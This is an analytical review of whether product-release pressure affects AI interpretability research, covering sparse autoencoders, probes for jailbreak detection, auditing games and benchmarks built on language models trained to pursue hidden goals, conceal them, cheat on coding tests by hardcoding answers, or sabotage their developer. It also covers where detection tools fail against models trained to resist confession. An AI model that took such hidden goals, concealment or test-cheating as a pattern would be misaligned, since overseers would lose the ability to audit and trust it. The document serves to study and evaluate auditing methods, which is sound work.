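By September 2026, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But he thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. He compared studying the dangers then to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria, and called current models an "almost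 endless gold mine of insight".

If he is right, extra time is most valuable when there is something interesting to study, and removing deadlines in 2023 would not have produced much deep research on deception. Google DeepMind's team gives much the same reason for changing direction. The argument is weaker for questions about how networks compute. Biologists learned a great deal about how genes are switched on and off by studying bacteria, even though bacteria are a poor guide to human psychology. Gao's small models serve a similar purpose.

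In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejected a complete pause and acknowledged a tension in Anthropic's strategy. A leading company has more influence over how others behave, but its lead also speeds up the field. By this account, Anthropic contributes to the shortage of time that it wants governments to ease.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei made his first appeal. A slowdown could help preserve its lead. This possible motive gives readers a reason to be careful with his proposals, but it doesn't explain his remark that a slowdown in 2023 would have been a waste, since he gains little by saying so.

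### Who blames releases?

Employees often complain publicly about competition. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies said that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, signed it. Gao added a comment that going slower would provide much-needed time. Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned AI at OpenAI, wrote that at the current pace, new and riskier models would appear every couple of weeks, and worried that work to reduce the risks might not keep up.

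Carroll comes closest to naming the release cycle, but none of the three said that it had changed which questions they study. Complaining about the race is also fairly easy when the heads of the companies do it too, including Amodei, who signed the same statement.

The podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports Nanda's view that the most ambitious version of interpretability is "probably dead" because the obstacles are too great to overcome before competition pushes companies to deploy AI that matches or exceeds people. This view does connect deployment with the choice of research, but it concerns the deployment of a future, much more capable system, so the time limit would still apply to a university researcher who never works on a launch.

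People who leave companies tend to speak more bluntly. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported that Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's alignment work, had left the company. William Saunders, who had left three months earlier, is the most relevant case because he managed interpretability research. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, he described running a team of four that tried to understand the components inside language models and released a free tool for examining them.

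Windows Central quotes Saunders, a former manager of interpretability research, as saying that when OpenAI releases things, its "priorities are more like a product company". In Futurism's *Safety Theater*, he accuses the company of putting newer and shinier products first. But his complaint is about how OpenAI treated safety as a whole, and he doesn't say that a launch made his own team drop a deep question or take up a shallow one.

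Two people who left Anthropic in 2026 were less specific. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of safeguards research warns of declining company values on departure*, Mrinank Sharma wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", without mentioning launch dates. Jacob Coxon, who resigned after four months, says in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that people under pressure to race have to cut corners, but that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving so soon, which makes it more likely that he was sincere but isn't evidence of how an interpretability team chooses its projects.

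### How far to trust these accounts

A current employee has obvious reasons not to blame the company's launch schedule, so a denial should change a reader's mind less than an admission would. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that launches influence a team's choice of problems. If they do, perhaps 80% of teams would deny it and 20% would admit it. If they don't, perhaps 95% would say so, and 5% would blame launches anyway. The chance that launches influence this team is then

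after a denial: 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95) ≈ 46%

after an admission: 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 80%

These percentages are guesses, but a denial is weak evidence if most teams would issue one whether or not it was true. Google DeepMind's statement about its autonomy should therefore count for little in either direction.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that their dismissal from the company's safety staff has made former colleagues afraid to speak. The three were defending their own conduct, so they are not neutral witnesses. But if they are even partly right, the lack of complaints about deadlines from OpenAI's researchers is weaker evidence than it used to be that deadlines aren't a problem.

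| Speaker | Main explanation or complaint | What they say about releases | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's team | Disappointing results, more interesting models, advanced AI may be near | Denies that it had to prove itself useful to Google | Current employees explaining their own decision |
| Gao | Strict tests make papers look unimpressive | Wants slower progress, but does not link it to the choice of problems | Defends a method that his own team developed |
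| Ngo | A culture of planning for impact | Nothing | Admits to knowing little about what went well or badly for Google DeepMind's team |
| Amodei | AI is advancing faster than people can understand it | Releases attract more attention than interpretability | Runs a company that could gain from a slowdown |
| Saunders | OpenAI behaved too much like a product company | Blames them directly | Criticises the company, not the choice of research problems |
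| Coxon | Racing leads people to cut corners | Blames competition in general | Spent only four months at Anthropic and did not work on interpretability |

Researchers' admissions that weaken their own case deserve more trust. Google DeepMind's team concedes that it may be missing breakthroughs, and Gao that full understanding may be impossible. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing of Anthropic's own safety documents that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The most relevant admission is still Anthropic's remark about its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. It is more useful than a general complaint about pressure because it concerns one review and a specific limit.

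Even honest researchers may not know what influenced them. A company can hire people who already like audits, and those people will truthfully say that nobody pushed them toward audits. Researchers also want to impress their colleagues, who may be busy with the next model. Neither influence requires an order from a manager or feels much like a deadline. Asking about specific events would produce better evidence than asking about motives. Researchers can probably remember which project they put aside in the month before the last launch, and whether they ever went back to it.

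## Experiments comparing task-driven and understanding-driven methods

Google DeepMind's team and Leo Gao disagree about whether researchers understand less when they judge their work by tasks. What each side's preferred methods revealed about a model in experiments provides some evidence.

### What SAE training rewards

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a long list of component strengths, *z*, most of which are zero. The decoder gives each component a direction and adds the directions together, each in proportion to its strength, to get a reconstruction *x̂*. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training goal, which is to minimise the average of

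‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the component strengths multiplied by *λ*, a number the researchers choose. A larger *λ* leaves fewer components active but makes the copy less accurate. Some newer designs limit the number of active components instead, with much the same trade-off.

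Neither term measures whether a component matches a concept the model uses. The model's own concepts may therefore not give the best score, although researchers hoped they would. Suppose a model represents every dog with two directions at right angles, "animal" and "dog", each at strength 1. An SAE with a component for each direction reproduces the activation perfectly and has a penalty of 2*λ*. An SAE with one component pointing diagonally between them, at strength √2, also reproduces it perfectly but has a penalty of only about 1.41*λ*, so training favours the merged component. The separate "animal" component then does not activate on dogs, and anyone using it to find animals would miss every dog. Researchers call this feature absorption.

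Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true components they knew. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, built each activation from about 20 of them, and trained SAEs of four designs. In the more realistic version, where some directions appeared much more often than others, the SAEs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them the most common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. Real activations may have a different structure, so these rates may not apply to them, but the experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right components.

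The same team then trained SAEs on real language models while keeping some parts at or near random values. These constrained SAEs did almost as well as normal ones on a test of how well short labels describe the components (0.87 against 0.90) and on a test of editing single facts (0.73 against 0.72). In one version, though, each direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, so it could still reach 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to that point. An SAE can learn quite a lot under that constraint, so the comparison is a stronger criticism of the tests than of SAEs.

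### Probes with and without an SAE

If sparse autoencoder (SAE) components match a model's concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should learn from less data and ignore more irrelevant patterns than a probe on the raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. They looked for conditions where SAEs seemed likely to help: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data.

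The main comparison simulates a researcher who trains several kinds of probe, picks the one that does best on validation data, and measures it on fresh data. With plenty of balanced training data, adding SAE probes to the options led to one being picked for 14 of the 113 tasks and slightly lowered average performance. Adding them also brought no meaningful gain when data was scarce or classes were unequal. Validation scores are unreliable when labels are wrong or test data is unfamiliar, so for those cases the team compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression and found that the SAE probe did worse on average.

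An earlier Anthropic experiment found a small advantage for SAEs. It used each component's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the values at the end. When they copied the Anthropic approach, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the simple probes a better way to combine information from the whole text, and the share fell to 8.7%. A team with a launch date could easily have stopped before building the stronger comparison and reported a result much more favourable to SAEs.

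Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task with an obvious safety use, detecting harmful requests. They trained probes on requests disguised with some jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's safeguards) and tested them on requests disguised with others. A linear probe on the raw activations scored above 0.999 out of 1 on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. No single SAE component could fit even the training data. A combination of about 20 components could, but it did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar jailbreaks.

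Part of the problem was that the SAE discarded information. Smith and colleagues compared a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions with one trained on the original activations. The probe on the reconstructions scored only 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of request but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, so a test on familiar data alone would have missed almost all of the loss. After these and similar results elsewhere, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

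SAEs did help researchers find faults in their data. Smith and colleagues noticed that an SAE component for question marks separated harmless requests from harmful ones well, because only their harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the main comparison, and the corrected data also helped the simple probes they were comparing with SAEs.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a sparse autoencoder (SAE) component that fired on ungrammatical text and often disagreed with the labels in a standard grammar dataset. Three language models checked 1,000 of the sentences and, by majority vote, judged 25% of the labels wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the component was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe. However, the ordinary probe could also identify errors in the dataset, so the SAE was convenient but not essential.

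Researchers also learned about the components themselves from the classification tasks. One component, labeled "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, but scored only 0.64 when the team translated the text into French. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the component responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. It represented an English phrase rather than the idea of a living room, which someone would have misunderstood from the label and the English examples alone.

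A poor score can be hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues point out that "harmful intent" may be a mixture of many concepts, or depend on the values of whoever labelled the data. Even a perfect SAE might then do worse than a probe trained to detect it. The result is evidence against using SAEs to detect harmful requests, but weaker evidence about whether their components are real parts of the model.

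### When the task is a poor guide

Once researchers doubted the training scores, they needed other measures. In *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, a hierarchical design called the Matryoshka SAE separated concepts much better than other designs, though its reconstructions were slightly worse. A researcher who ranked designs by reconstruction would have passed it over. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found only a slight improvement in probing, too small to distinguish from chance. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they warn that reconstruction may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

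But the replacement tests can also be unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that two of six widely used tests could give an SAE a worse score the longer it trained. Chanin also trained four similar SAEs, each from three random starting points, and scored them on 34 measures. Only seven measures reliably distinguished the SAEs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different SAE scored best in each of the three rounds of training.

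Researchers therefore had only noisy measures of what they cared about more, although they could precisely measure something they cared little about. The most reliable of the six tests used Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, and a similar test with only five datasets was less reliable. Building a good proxy task takes work, and a team that skips that work can mistake noise for progress as easily as a team with no task.

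### The hidden-goal game

The best-known test of whether investigators can find a planted goal is the auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a version in which researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku in two stages.

In the first stage, researchers trained the model on invented documents about a nonexistent research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score an AI model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. In the second stage, researchers trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Its secret goal was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

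Four teams who did not know the model's goal used auditing tools to look for it, and three found it. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in this early work depended crucially on access to the model's training data. The invented documents in that data practically stated the goal.

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic researchers gave the same game to AI agents that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. A single agent won 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. These rates may be too high because the researchers had used the game while developing the agents. They wanted to automate audits partly because unassisted people might not keep up as AI development accelerates, which is a concern about the pace of releases as well as about method.

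Winning depended on interpretability tools and on searching the training data by meaning. But the SAE helped the agents only if its training data included the invented documents, and they failed with an SAE trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that the SAE worked as a complicated form of "semantic search" that retrieved incriminating text. Their own agents found the documents almost immediately when they could search only the data from the first stage. Agents that could also search the later data did worse because they assumed the problem had started there.

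Finding the text is a legitimate way to win, and it would be useful in a real audit if the training data described the cause of a problem. But it explains little about the model's internal steps, and it wouldn't help with a goal that no document describes.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Testing tools on one model can't show which of them work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or a secret preference for Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two kinds of training to stop the models confessing.

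An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt. Each percentage below therefore comes from 896 attempts.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Attempts that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text; a second AI writes the openings | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message; a second AI writes the prompts | 53.2% |
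| The model has to begin its answer with certain words; a second AI chooses them | 51.6% |
| Reports of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's text. Tools that read or change activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but did slightly worse than chat alone on the models trained more strongly against confession. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. In one case, an SAE raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 attempts, but other tools reached 14 or 15.

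A tool can score low even when it finds useful evidence, because the agent using it may not follow up. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The SAE showed components for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". A stronger model might use the same clues better.

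The results also depend heavily on how the researchers made the models. Across all tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which type most resembles a model that develops a bad goal by accident.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release audit. A person working with an auditing agent identified the three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag the two harmless ones. Tossing a coin for each model would give that result about 3% of the time. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, so this was an easy test.

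In both *AuditBench* and the sabotage test, an investigator can succeed by identifying what a model does. A team that chose its methods by these scores would have no reason to explain how the model does it. A task can reward a deeper answer if its designers require one, as in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' version of the hidden-goal game. There, an agent wins only by finding the common cause of dozens of odd behaviours, which is that the model knows it is exploiting biases in reward models. Identifying this cause also makes it possible to predict other behaviours.

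### Circuits in models built to be readable

The strongest result for the ambitious approach comes from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights, the adjustable numbers that connect a model's parts, to be zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights, and they gradually reduced how many they kept, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many others.

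The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of the model's parts, or circuit, that could still do the task well. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects the opening mark and another records which kind it is. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the position where the model has to choose the closing mark.

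The circuits passed Gao's averaging test. The model could still do each task with everything outside the circuit frozen, so the circuit was sufficient, and removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so it was also necessary. Gao and colleagues accept that the test is imperfect and that full confidence would require a stricter one.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far. Two opening brackets average 0.2 over 10 units of text, but only 0.02 over 100. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. This explanation does well on all three measures of depth because it describes the mechanism step by step, part of it applies to other models, and it led the researchers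 to predict a mistake nobody had looked for.

The researchers took only about a day to interpret each of three circuits by hand. They chose tasks that looked simple, and that time does not include developing the method or training the models. Still, researchers can answer a deep question quickly once they have the right model.

The main obstacle is building that model. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, so the method can't scale up to the leading models. To study an existing model, the researchers trained a new sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. Changing how the sparse model represented the quotation mark made the ordinary model much more likely to choose the other kind of quotation mark. A second test had a weaker effect, and both tests used a model with only four layers. The team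 suggests building a bridged sparse model for a narrow subject, such as deception, instead of for everything a large model does.

Later work supports the claim that sparse models are easier to read. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights and could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones, far more than in ordinary models. But the finding concerns models designed to be readable, so an auditor with a finished commercial model and six weeks before launch can't use this method on the whole model.

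### Activations in words

Natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions and back, work on existing models. Apart from a penalty that helps keep the text readable, their training minimises only the reconstruction error, the first term of the SAE formula, so it does not directly reward true descriptions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies of the model on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. Without this step, some early runs produced garbled text even as their reconstruction scores improved. The finished autoencoders account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. This figure alone is weak evidence that the descriptions are right, because SAEs with similar scores missed most of the true directions in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test.

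More convincing evidence comes from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian, well before it wrote anything in that language. This gave researchers a hypothesis they could check by another method. They searched the training data and found faulty examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

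The team also tested whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", they edited the description to refer to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model using the difference between them. The model switched to rhymes such as "mouse" or "house", but the method worked only about half the time.

The researchers warn that the descriptions often include false claims. For example, one description of a passage on Korean history named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. False claims remained common throughout training. General themes were more reliable than details, and recurring claims more reliable than isolated ones. But the researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, because claims about what the model was thinking can't be checked in the same way.

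In the hidden-goal game, agents with these descriptions could find the root cause without access to the training data. SAEs trained on the same general text did not reliably help. Two details may have favoured the new method. The describing model began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had already absorbed the invented Oxford paper. The team also changed the scoring rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, because it thought the old rules undervalued such evidence.

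The descriptions helped agents connect the odd behaviours to one cause but did not help them find many more of the behaviours. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions also do not explain the algorithm that produces a behaviour. Using the descriptions is slow because each activation takes about 500 units of text to describe. Covering a whole transcript is impractical if it is longer than about 10,000 units, so auditors have to choose which parts to read.

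### Depth, tasks and time

| Work | Share of the mechanism explained | Carry-over to other models | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE probes | Little, since a probe only detects information | Main results similar in a Gemma and a Llama model | The expected advantage over simple probes did not appear |
| *AuditBench* | None needed to succeed | Depends on how researchers planted the behaviour | Agents can test a guess by questioning the model |
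| Sparse circuits | Every step, for a few simple tasks | Ordinary models shared one weakness | Correctly predicted failures on long lists |
| Natural language autoencoders | What a model represents, but not its algorithm | The method works on several models | Led to faulty training data; edits changed rhymes about half the time |

Understanding-driven work produced the most complete explanations, but only of models far simpler than those companies release. Task-driven work did not prevent understanding, and with SAEs it corrected a mistaken belief that had persisted through years of improving reconstruction scores. The depth of the explanations depended largely on what researchers had to show to succeed.

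These experiments compared methods, tools and models but did not vary deadlines, so they can't show that a launch date makes a team choose a shallower question. The difference between sparse circuits and audit tools can't be used to measure the effect of a deadline either, because the two also differ in model size and the difficulty of the behaviour.

*AuditBench* would make such an experiment fairly easy. Its agents stopped investigating after writing 25,000 tokens. Researchers could give some agents a fifth of that limit and others five times as much, and let each choose between naming a behaviour and explaining its cause. The results would apply to AI agents, which don't face the career and peer pressures that human researchers do, but they would at least show whether less time alone leads an investigator to choose the easier question.
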